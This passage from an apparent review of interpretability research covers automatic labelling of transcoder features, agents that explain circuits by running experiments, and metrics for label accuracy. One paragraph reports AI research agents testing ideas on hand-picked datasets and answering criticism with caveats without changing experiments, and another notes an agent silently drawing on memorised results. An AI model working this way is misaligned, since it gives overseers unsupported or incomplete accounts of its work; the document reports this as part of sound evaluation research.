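The clearest success came from 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", half about US states and half about other countries. Patel and colleagues heavily pruned the graphs for these prompts and checked whether any group of features represented the intermediate state or country. The pipeline found such a group for 97 prompts. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature, but GPT-5 mini hadn't put it in a group. The last graph had no such feature after pruning.

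The researchers used a program to match group names to the expected state or country, then corrected its errors by hand. For example, it had failed to match "Portuguese" with "Portugal".

GPT-5 mini sees the prompt while writing the labels and already knows that Dallas is in Texas, so it could label a vague feature for American places "Texas" because it fits the question. To prevent this, the instructions allow it to use the prompt only to resolve ambiguities and require group names to come from the feature labels. A manual check of the "Texas (state)" feature found that its label was faithful to its activating texts. Hiding the prompt from GPT-5 mini would be a more direct test, but Patel and colleagues don't report doing this.

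When the researchers steered the intermediate groups, setting a group's features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, both on prompts the model normally gets right and on those it gets wrong. This shows that the groups affect the answer, but pruning had already selected features for their influence on the output, and the researchers report no comparison with equally influential features from other groups. The result is weaker evidence for the labels than a successful swap would be.

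Hanna and colleagues had done one such swap in Gemma 2 2B with groups they made by hand. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Birardi and Paulo's larger experiment similarly supports automatic groups, but it used a different grouping method.

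Finding a "Texas" group also doesn't show how much the model relies on it. The pipeline could produce the same list of groups whether the model mainly used the two-step route or a shortcut like the one Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A reader would have to compare the edges between the groups, or steer the groups, to tell which route the model relied on more.

### The same questions with neurons

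Patel and colleagues repeated the 100 prompts with graphs of neurons, built with ADAG's code. To keep the comparison fair, they collected activating texts from the same corpus as the transcoder examples. They also wrote separate labels for each neuron's positive and negative activations. Neuronpedia has since added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, which should make this preparation easier for those models.

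The pipeline grouped a smaller share of the neurons, but Patel and colleagues had kept enough of them that the counts were comparable, with about 32 grouped neurons per graph and 27 grouped transcoder features. The neuron graphs still lacked some useful groups. The one for the Burlington prompt had no "Vermont" group, though the transcoder graph did, and the one for Wilmington, Delaware, lacked the groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey. The researchers don't report how often the neuron graphs contained the intermediate step, so it's unclear how common this problem is.

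The missing "Vermont" group is some evidence against the concern about prior knowledge. GPT-5 mini received the same prompt in both cases and must have been able to place Burlington in Vermont, but it didn't create the group when the neuron labels didn't support it.

Neurons may be harder to group than transcoder features because the texts that activate them are more mixed. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's translation example, the label for a transcoder feature for "red" would almost certainly mention the colour, while the label for a polysemantic neuron might describe something else. The pipeline would then leave the neuron out, even if it helped to produce the answer.

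### Why the labels fail on addition

On arithmetic, the pipeline produced recognisable groups that explained very little. Patel and colleagues compared them with the two routes Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding 36 and 59. One route estimates the size of the answer, with features for adding something near 57 and for a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit. A "lookup" feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the routes give 95.

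The prompts were additions of two- and three-digit numbers, and the groups had names such as "digit tokens", "plus sign", "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'". A judge model classified 65% of the names as describing surface tokens and 29% as describing numbers to produce, and almost none of the names described an arithmetic mechanism.

These groups nevertheless scored well. On 20 of the graphs, they scored 87% for feature detection and 70% for text detection. The feature detection score is higher than the 66.6% for human groups on the earlier prompts, which shows that a high score guarantees little. A judge can easily recognise a group of features for digits, but the group doesn't show how the model adds them.

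Ordinary texts that activate such features are a poor guide to what the features do. The lookup feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also active on academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helps to predict the final 5. An explainer that saw a few such citations would probably write a label about years or journals. Lindsey and colleagues recognised the feature's role by plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

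These graphs may also lack some of the structure that the test was designed to find. Nobody has shown that Gemma 2 2B adds in the same way as Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the graph for 114 + 405 explains only the first digit of 519. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), probes (small classifiers that try to read information from a model's activations) identified the last digit of a three-digit answer less than 24% of the time while a Gemma model was producing the first digit. The graph is therefore unlikely to contain a complete route for the last digit.

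The model should still contain circuits that explain how it adds. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models of this kind have a main circuit for the digit they are about to write, and a smaller one that may determine whether a carry changes it. For 114 + 405, a useful explanation would show that adding the hundreds digits, 1 and 4, gives the 5. The group name "digit 1/4" describes possible inputs to that step but not the addition.

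The difference between the two tasks suggests that single-feature labels are enough when the activating texts name the concepts involved. The texts that activate the "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" features usually contain those names, so a reader who knows some geography can guess how the groups fit together. But a step in addition is a relation between two numbers, and that relation may never appear in the activating texts. Patel and colleagues think better descriptions and grouping instructions might still recover the arithmetic steps, but they haven't tested this.

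The pipeline ignores each feature's layer, the token on which it is active, and the attributions between features, and better wording would not supply this evidence. Two "Texas" features in different layers could have identical labels even if one activates the other. GPT-5 mini would probably put them in one group, which would hide the connection. ADAG's "Dallas Texas" group may hide a connection in this way. People who trace circuits often work backwards from the output, which lets them choose features by what they contribute to the answer.

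## Agents that explain circuits by running experiments

In the pipelines described so far, researchers decide in advance what evidence a language model receives. Patel and colleagues, for example, used the same three passes on every graph, so GPT-5 mini had no way to test a doubtful label. An agent can instead run code or other tools, read the results, and choose its next step. To explain a circuit, it proposes what one part does, changes that part while the subject model runs, and revises the explanation if the result contradicts it.

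Goodfire's agents run experiments to explain neurons, and *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes agents that test explanations of single features and neurons. The two main studies of circuits use larger components. They give the agent a list of attention heads and whole MLP blocks that earlier analysis found to matter, and ask it to explain each one. Neither study uses transcoder features.

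### How an agent explains a component

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 84 small transformers with known circuits. Each transformer implements a short program for a task such as counting or sorting. An earlier project trained the transformers so that particular components carry out particular steps of the program, while the weights resemble those of an ordinary model. Khan and colleagues used the programs to write reference descriptions for 163 components (120 MLP blocks and 43 attention heads). The agent receives the list of components and some example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task.

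One program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c, x, a", the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. The circuit consists of an MLP block that marks whether each token is "x" and an attention head in the next layer that averages these marks over all tokens up to the current one.

Khan and colleagues' system, HyVE, analyses one component at a time, starting with observation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, it found that the MLP block's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other tokens, while those outputs differed from one another by only 0.04 to 0.07. The agent then proposed that the block detects "x". To test this, it replaced the block's output for "x" with the output for another token, and then did the reverse. The effects were 0.97 and 0.99 on a normalised scale, which supported the hypothesis.

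If a test contradicts the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. After finishing the last component, it gives each component a role tag and a one-sentence description, and it describes the whole task. There are five tags: indicators detect a property, mappers transform a single input, combiners merge several inputs, aggregators summarise several positions, and routers move information between positions.

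One agent's explanation of the attention head in the same circuit passed its test but was partly wrong. The agent wrote that the head attends mainly to "x" tokens, but the head attends equally to all the tokens so far, which is how it gets the right fraction of "x" tokens. On the last token of "c, x, a", equal attention gives (0 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1/3, while attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 would give 0.8. The agent's test replaced the head's output with its average value and checked whether the fraction changed. This could show that the head matters, but not how it distributes its attention.

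### Proposing explanations and testing them

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four models. Two language models scored each description as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1), and the lower score counted:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Average description score | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
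| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role-tag scores make the agents look better than they are. Each tag applies either only to MLP blocks or only to heads, so answering "mapper" for every MLP block and "aggregator" for every head would score 64%. Qwen's 67% is only three points higher. The description scores are more informative, and even the best is only 0.59.

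To find out where the process fails, people rated the agents' work on 17 components. The three commercial models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations, averaging 1.94 out of 2. Their test plans were weaker, averaging 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. In a task about spam keywords, for example, an agent proposed that an MLP block combines information from earlier tokens, which an MLP block can't do by itself. The agent's planned test only checked whether the block and one of its neurons affected the answer, so it couldn't expose the mistake.

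GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but almost half of its code stopped with an error, and it left more components unresolved than the other two commercial models. Common faults were arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, and token positions off by one because of the start-of-text marker.

These ratings suggest that testing is the harder part, but the sample is small. The two raters also agreed much less about the plans (a kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about the final descriptions (0.83). A proposal can follow from the observations and still be wrong, so the rating of 1.94 doesn't mean that nearly all the first proposals were correct.

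Skipping the tests lowered the share of correct task descriptions from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude. It made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Qwen, which had the most trouble running code. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model but no prescribed steps. It described as many tasks correctly as HyVE did, but ran interventions in only 15. In 12 it relied on observations alone, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the subject model.

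### An addition circuit in Llama

For a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used ten components of Llama 3 8B that earlier work had linked to sums of three numbers. Five are attention heads that carry the numbers to the last token. The researchers also included four components that seem to promote the answer but have almost no effect when removed. One of them is the model's last MLP block. When the researchers multiplied its output by the unembedding matrix, the correct answer was among the top five tokens 57% of the time, but removing the block lowered the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

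Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini had the highest description score on the small transformers, but here it had one correct, two partly correct and seven wrong. Its errors came mainly from treating signs of the answer in a component's output as evidence that the component caused the answer. Labeling features by the tokens they promote risks the same error.

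Claude's analysis of one head shows the advantage of an agent that can revise its hypothesis. The head attends mostly to the third number, so Claude first proposed that the head was a main route for that number. Removing the head had no effect on accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup for two others, removed all three, and found a large effect. In the researchers' own measurements, accuracy was 41% without the other two heads and 12% without all three. A pipeline that removed one component at a time would have found no role for this head.

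### Comparing agents with published research

Most circuits in ordinary models have no source program to supply the right answers. A common alternative is to check whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with six published analyses:

| Task | Model | Components | Expert groups |
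|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient ("Mary and John") | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Complete a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recall an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA 7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, could examine a head's attention, read which tokens its output promoted, and replace that output with the head's output on another prompt. It used 14.2 tool calls per component on average and often wrote new prompts. For example, it tested a head that copies the recipient's name on sentences with three people and sentences about companies. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, and GPT-5 matched each description to one of the experts' descriptions.

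The agent often agreed with the experts, but rarely on everything. Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanations in a single pass. Either the extra experiments added little, or agreement with experts is a poor measure of what the experiments added. Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the measure.

The published answers can be incomplete or wrong. Earlier researchers had described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to that token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the published answer.

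Agreement also doesn't measure how the agent reached its conclusion. An agent that tested several alternatives gets the same score as one that guessed, as in the comparison with Claude Code.

The paper may also have been in the agent's training data. Claude Opus 4.1 could list heads from the GPT-2 circuit for the "Mary and John" task, and describe their roles, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit. Claude's prior knowledge would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms.

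Even without such memories, a model can sometimes guess. Claude didn't recall the paper about objects in boxes, but it often described a similar mechanism after seeing one example. The task about years is even easier to guess. The experts assigned all the heads to finding the first year and all the MLP blocks to comparing it with possible later years, so knowing a component's type is enough to choose the right description.

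To find out how much Claude relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results for the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled version:

(1 − α) · original + α · shuffled

Accuracy fell substantially when α was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain Claude's performance. The small effect at lower values is harder to interpret. If a tool originally gave "Mary" a probability of 0.9, then with α at 0.5, "Mary" would keep about 0.45 and the shuffled half would put another 0.45 on a random token. Over several prompts, the correct names would still stand out. Claude may therefore have inferred the original results from the noisy outputs, or it may have filled in missing information from memory.

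### Scoring groups without expert answers

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no reference descriptions. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output.

The researchers exchange the weights that determine which tokens two heads attend to, run the model on 40 prompts, and compare the probabilities of the next token before and after. They then do the same with the weights that determine what the heads copy. They measure each change by the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after, and M is their average, it is:

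D = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of likely tokens have nothing in common. For example, if "Mary" falls from 90% to 50% and "John" rises from 10% to 50%, the distance is 0.38. If exchanging the other set of weights gives 0.10, the distance between the two heads is the average of the two values, 0.24.

The last step is to calculate a silhouette score, which compares each head's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group:

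s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other heads in its group and b is the average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Take four heads with these invented distances:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | – | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | – | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Head 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 |
| Head 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – |

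If an agent groups heads 1 and 2 together and heads 3 and 4 together, head 1 has a = 0.1 and b = (0.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.45, so its score is 0.78. The average over all four heads is 0.67. If the agent instead pairs head 1 with head 3 and head 2 with head 4, the average drops to −0.19.

On the five circuits that Haklay and colleagues scored, the experts' groups had scores between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups had scores between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups fell between the two, averaging from −0.13 to 0.07. In four of the five circuits, groups with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts' groups. Since the agent's groups vary a lot from run to run, a researcher could use the score to choose the best of several runs.

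The measure evaluates groups, not their descriptions, so a false label would not lower a sensible group's score. It could also make two unrelated heads look alike if neither affects the output much, or if other heads compensate for the exchange, as the backup heads in Llama might. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

### Would a stronger model solve these problems?

The models in both studies are no longer the strongest available, and newer agents have far less trouble with code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the papers firmly rejected both results. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked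 or artificial datasets, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults.

The study covers only two projects, neither about circuits, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, the faults resemble the incomplete tests that Khan and colleagues found. The design also removes the problem of memorization, since an agent can't have read an unpublished paper. Researchers could apply this design to circuit analyses before publishing them.

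*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents on a task closer to circuit analysis. Each agent had to search about 131,000 SAE features for the one that best represented a concept, using test sentences it wrote itself. The best agent's features scored 92.9 out of 100 at separating texts about the concept from other texts, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The best score for steering was only 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features.

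Some agents designed a good test and then misread the result. Looking for a feature for Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 compared a Portuguese sentence with its English translation, but chose a feature that was more active on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). The same model read its results correctly on another task, where it rejected a candidate feature for cats because the feature was also active on "Copycat killer".

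Automatic checks could catch some of these errors. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues used an agent to rerun the code of 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people. Under a strict standard that counted a failure in any of three runs, more than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the methods and evidence supported the conclusions. The checking agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found, and 51 that they had missed. When it could read the projects but not run the code, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%.

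Better models won't correct mistakes in the published answers, and they may make memorization a bigger problem, because their training data will probably include more circuit papers. Khan and colleagues' reference descriptions are public too, so future models may have seen them.

### From heads to features

The cycle of proposing, testing and revising explanations works equally well for features. An agent can steer a feature or a supernode much as it removes an attention head, and it can start with more specific evidence, such as the texts that activate a feature and its measured connections.

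The main difference is the number of parts. Testing all 585 features in one of Patel and colleagues' larger graphs would take about 8,300 tool calls at 14 each, so an agent would probably have to start by testing groups of features. Testing features one at a time could also miss a role that many features share, since removing any one of them might have as little effect as removing the backup head in Llama. An agent that can also examine heads could, however, investigate why a model attends to one token and not another, which standard attribution graphs leave out.

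*Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, applies agents directly to attribution graphs of transcoder features. A user asks a question about the model, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features, and the agents follow connections through the graph to answer it. For some tasks they can also steer features. On three safety-related tasks, the system matched or outperformed task-specific methods that don't use the graph. These results concern the agents' answers, which could be right even if an agent misunderstood some of the features along the way.

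## Accuracy of circuit-based labels compared with single-feature labels

An agent can answer a question about a model correctly even if it misreads some of the model's features, so labels need separate accuracy tests. A fair comparison of circuit-based and activation-based labels would use the same features, texts, explainer and scoring method for both, and give each method the same number of attempts. Some features are much harder to label than others, so a method that labels only the easy ones will look better than it is. More text or a stronger explainer can improve any method's labels.

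Golimblevskaia and colleagues meet several of these conditions in their tests of WeightLens, which labels features from their weights, and CircuitLens, which traces what activated a feature. They tested transcoder features from ten layers of Gemma 2 2B and compared the results with two activation-based baselines. The first was Neuronpedia's existing labels, though they knew of no detailed description of how those labels were made. The second was MaxAct\*, a pipeline from the FADE paper that collects a feature's 1,000 strongest activations and shows the explainer 15 of the texts. Tokens that activate the feature more strongly have more brackets around them.

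The scores come from four FADE metrics. Clarity tests a label on newly written texts, responsiveness and purity test it on natural texts, and faithfulness measures the effect of steering the feature.

### Labels from weights

The WeightLens test covered about 250 features per layer. These are the average scores over the ten layers:

| Label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
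| WeightLens, activating tokens only | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens, with promoted tokens | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens, both lists rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct\* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

In every layer, the simplest WeightLens labels had higher clarity but lower purity than both baselines. Their lead in responsiveness was small and came entirely from the later layers. MaxAct\* did better in the first four layers tested.

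WeightLens scores higher on clarity partly because it keeps only tokens that activate the feature by themselves. A text written about such a token will probably activate the feature too, so WeightLens has already run something close to the clarity test before it produces a label. The higher clarity is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the label covers everything the feature responds to.

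Purity tests a label's coverage better than clarity does. For example, the label "receptor" can have high clarity because texts about receptors activate the feature. But the label omits the plotting code that also activates the feature, and each code sample among the strong activations lowers the label's purity.

Adding the tokens that a feature promotes lowered clarity from 0.63 to 0.56. A likely reason is that the evaluating model then writes some of its texts about words that the feature helps to produce, and those words don't necessarily activate the feature. If so, correct information about a feature's effects can lower clarity.

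### Labels from traced texts

The CircuitLens test used the same scores. Some versions of CircuitLens drew their texts from a corpus of 24 million tokens, and others from the 2.3 billion tokens that MaxAct\* used:

| Label | Corpus | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens, inputs only | 24 million | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| CircuitLens, inputs and outputs | 24 million | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
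| CircuitLens, inputs and outputs, plus WeightLens tokens | 24 million | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens, inputs only | 2.3 billion | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| CircuitLens, inputs and outputs | 2.3 billion | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct\* | 2.3 billion | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Neuronpedia | Its own | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The most closely matched comparison is between CircuitLens and MaxAct\* on the larger corpus, where both drew on texts that activated each feature most strongly. The full version of CircuitLens had higher clarity in all ten layers and higher responsiveness in nine. Its purity was higher in four layers, equal in three and lower in the last three. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also report that circuit-based labels were far less likely to have extremely low clarity.

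This is good evidence that the whole CircuitLens pipeline produces clearer labels than MaxAct\*, though some of the improvement may come from clustering the texts rather than tracing them.

Tracing a feature's effect on the output made little difference, raising clarity from 0.60 to 0.62 on the larger corpus. But clarity, responsiveness and purity all depend on what activates a feature, so they can't properly measure how well a label describes the feature's effects.

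With the smaller corpus, about a hundredth of the size, CircuitLens matched the average clarity of MaxAct\* but had much lower responsiveness and purity. Adding WeightLens tokens raised its clarity above that of MaxAct\* in eight of the ten layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that combining the two methods makes labels less dependent on the corpus. This holds for clarity, but the combined labels scored 0.12 lower than MaxAct\* on responsiveness and 0.13 lower on purity.

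CircuitLens sampled the two corpora differently, so the gap between them isn't purely an effect of size. It used the full range of activations on the smaller corpus and only the top activations on the larger one. Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that the full range represents a feature more accurately, and the 2024 study of SAE labels also found that wider sampling worked better on average. The amount of text is therefore the more likely cause of the gap, but confirming this would require a test that varied corpus size and sampling separately.

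Scores from the two tests are not comparable. MaxAct\* labels averaged 0.50 for clarity in the WeightLens test and 0.43 in the CircuitLens test. The baselines scored almost the same in both tests for layers 4, 10, 15 and 23, but lower in the CircuitLens test for the other six layers, which suggests that the CircuitLens test used harder features in those six. WeightLens tokens also raised clarity by an average of 0.13 in layers 4, 10, 15 and 23, compared with 0.04 in the other six. Differences between layers in the CircuitLens test may therefore come from the choice of features.

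### Why steering one feature changes so little

Faithfulness was low for every method, averaging 0.03 to 0.04 in both tests. If a concept appears in 10% of continuations with its feature switched off, a score of 0.04 means the best steering raises this to only 13.6%.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to how transcoders work. An SAE trained on the residual stream describes the whole stream at one layer, so one of its features can account for much of a concept's presence there. A transcoder feature describes only part of what one MLP block adds. Suppose ten features in several layers each add one unit in the direction for "Texas". Removing one leaves nine units and doubling it gives eleven, so neither change is likely to affect the output much. The highest scores, up to 0.15, were in layer 25, the model's last layer, where no later layer can compensate for the change.

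A low faithfulness score therefore doesn't mean that a label is wrong. The measure also can't rank the methods, because labels of very different quality all score close to zero. So the comparison lacks a useful test of output effects, where circuit-based labels might have their greatest advantage.

A feature's activations are a poor guide to its effects on the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma 2 9B. They ranked SAE features by how closely their activations were related to the model's answers. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model predicts "Turkish" with a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the top feature barely changed that probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though the first ablation changed the activations four times as much. The researchers picked this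 example after the main analysis to illustrate the problem.

Guo and colleagues also prove a general version of the result. Ordinary texts reveal a model's response only to the kinds of activation that occur in them. Steering can push the activations in a direction in which they never vary on those texts. Two models could then give identical outputs on all the texts but respond differently to steering, and no statistic based only on those activations and outputs could distinguish them.

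The gradient of the output correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91–97% of cases across four pairs of models and SAEs, compared with 17–35% for a linear fit to the activations. Some of the linear fit's failures are probably predictions of no effect, because the fit uses only the last token and misses features that are active earlier. These results support using gradients to describe what a feature does, but they don't directly validate CircuitLens's output traces, which hold attention weights constant.

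### Scoring groups of features

Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest measuring faithfulness for groups of features or whole circuits. This requires measuring the group's effect directly, because the effects of single features can be misleading. Suppose a response is 1 if at least one of two features is present and 0 if neither is. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing both reduces the response to 0. Even the best sum of single effects misses a third of the variation among the four combinations of present and absent features.

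In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how common such interactions are among SAE features. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token, and sampled 384 of the 65,536 ways to keep or remove them. They fitted a sum of single-feature effects to 256 of these samples and tested its predictions on the other 128.

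The sum of single-feature effects missed some of the variation in all 57 settings, but often very little. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, it missed a median of about 2%. Across the 18 main settings, the predicted ranking of the combinations had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking, and adding a term for each pair of features raised this to 0.996. The effects of combining steering directions were much less predictable. On MMLU-Pro questions, the correlation was 0.59 with single effects alone and 0.78 with pair terms added.

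Adding up the effects of single features may therefore be acceptable for predicting the result of removing a few active features, but it predicts the result of steering a group poorly. Ma and colleagues tested features at a single layer, whereas the members of a supernode usually come from several. Features in different layers can activate one another or compensate for one another's loss, so their effects may well be harder to add up.

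### Faults in the features

Some errors remain even with the best label, because the feature itself is irregular. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether SAE features activate on all the texts they should. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen texts that activate a feature, without any label, and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

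Most features with high label scores activated on most of the new texts, but some did not. In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. The new texts seem to have been suitable. In a blind test, people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

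Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The true figures may be lower, since the test left out rare features and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of features in the largest SAEs. Tian and colleagues didn't test transcoders.

One cause of low sensitivity is that a narrower feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. A feature in Gemma 2 9B activates on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each feature's label looked accurate on its own, and an expert noticed the arbitrary boundary only by comparing the two. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report this example in *DECODE*, which presents a visual tool to help researchers find out why labels fail.

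Three experts used the tool on 16,384 SAE features. Each spent about two hours and reached a final verdict on 85–106 features by hand, and a classifier extended these judgments to the rest. By this method, 45–51% of the features had good labels. Another 43–46% were "noisy", meaning the texts that activate them have no clear pattern. The explainers had missed a pattern in only 5–9% of cases.

These percentages are rough because nearly all of the judgments behind them came from the classifier, which was much less accurate than the experts. One of the tool's developers, with help from a language model, made a reference set of 233 features. On a scale where 1 is perfect and every category has equal weight, the experts' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 against this set, and the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Still, all three experts found noisy features to be the main problem. Automatic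 label scores were bad at detecting them. A baseline using only these scores and fixed thresholds identified 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classed 58% of them as well explained.

Circuit evidence could help with some of these features. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings, or with a clear effect but no clear input, may deserve their own category. For instance, the feature that CircuitLens traced to mentions of things already introduced might well look noisy to an explainer given only its activations.

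Circuit evidence helps less with gaps like the one at "state". CircuitLens starts from texts that activate a feature, so it can miss texts that should have activated it but didn't. If a feature responds to only an arbitrary subset of a concept, its label can be too broad even when a trace correctly explains each activation.

The sensitivity study also found in early trials that adding an automatic label to the prompt made GPT-4.1-mini's texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general. The higher clarity of WeightLens and CircuitLens labels suggests that they improve on this, since clarity also depends on whether newly written texts activate the feature.

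### Labels for untrained models

A label can also be accurate without revealing anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models, probably because a random network still receives a different vector for each token, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words. These features are easy to label, but an untrained model can't use them for anything. Heap and colleagues recommend using random models as a routine baseline and measuring how abstract features are.

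WeightLens may have the same problem. It does best on features that respond to particular tokens. These features are the most likely to appear in a randomised model, and WeightLens's single-token test would accept them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared their methods' labels with other labels but didn't test the methods on a randomised model, so their scores don't show how much of the result depends on training.

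Causal methods can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper cites similar results from AI research, including studies in which circuit-finding methods produced plausible explanations of random networks.

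The paper's basic remedy is to run the same method on B randomised versions of the model and count how many, n, score at least as well as the real one. The probability of such a result by chance is then estimated as:

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised models, p is 1/21 (0.048) if none matches the real model and 2/21 (0.095) if one does. Researchers can randomise all the weights or only one block, depending on what they want to rule out. When the paper applied the test to probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

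Several explanations can fit the same model. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), methods based on prediction, such as SAEs, usually have this problem because too little evidence constrains them. The paper says causal methods have it because networks often contain several routes that are each sufficient for the same answer, so experiments can support incompatible circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two published analyses of the same model on the same task that both looked valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. They rate circuits well for identifying causes but poorly for unification, because researchers tend to explain each circuit separately even when related tasks share components.

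Causal controls address part of this criticism. In Birardi and Paulo's swaps between US states, correctly labelled groups did far better than random features or shuffled labels, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. An untrained model can't reliably name Austin as the capital of Texas, so it couldn't pass the test.

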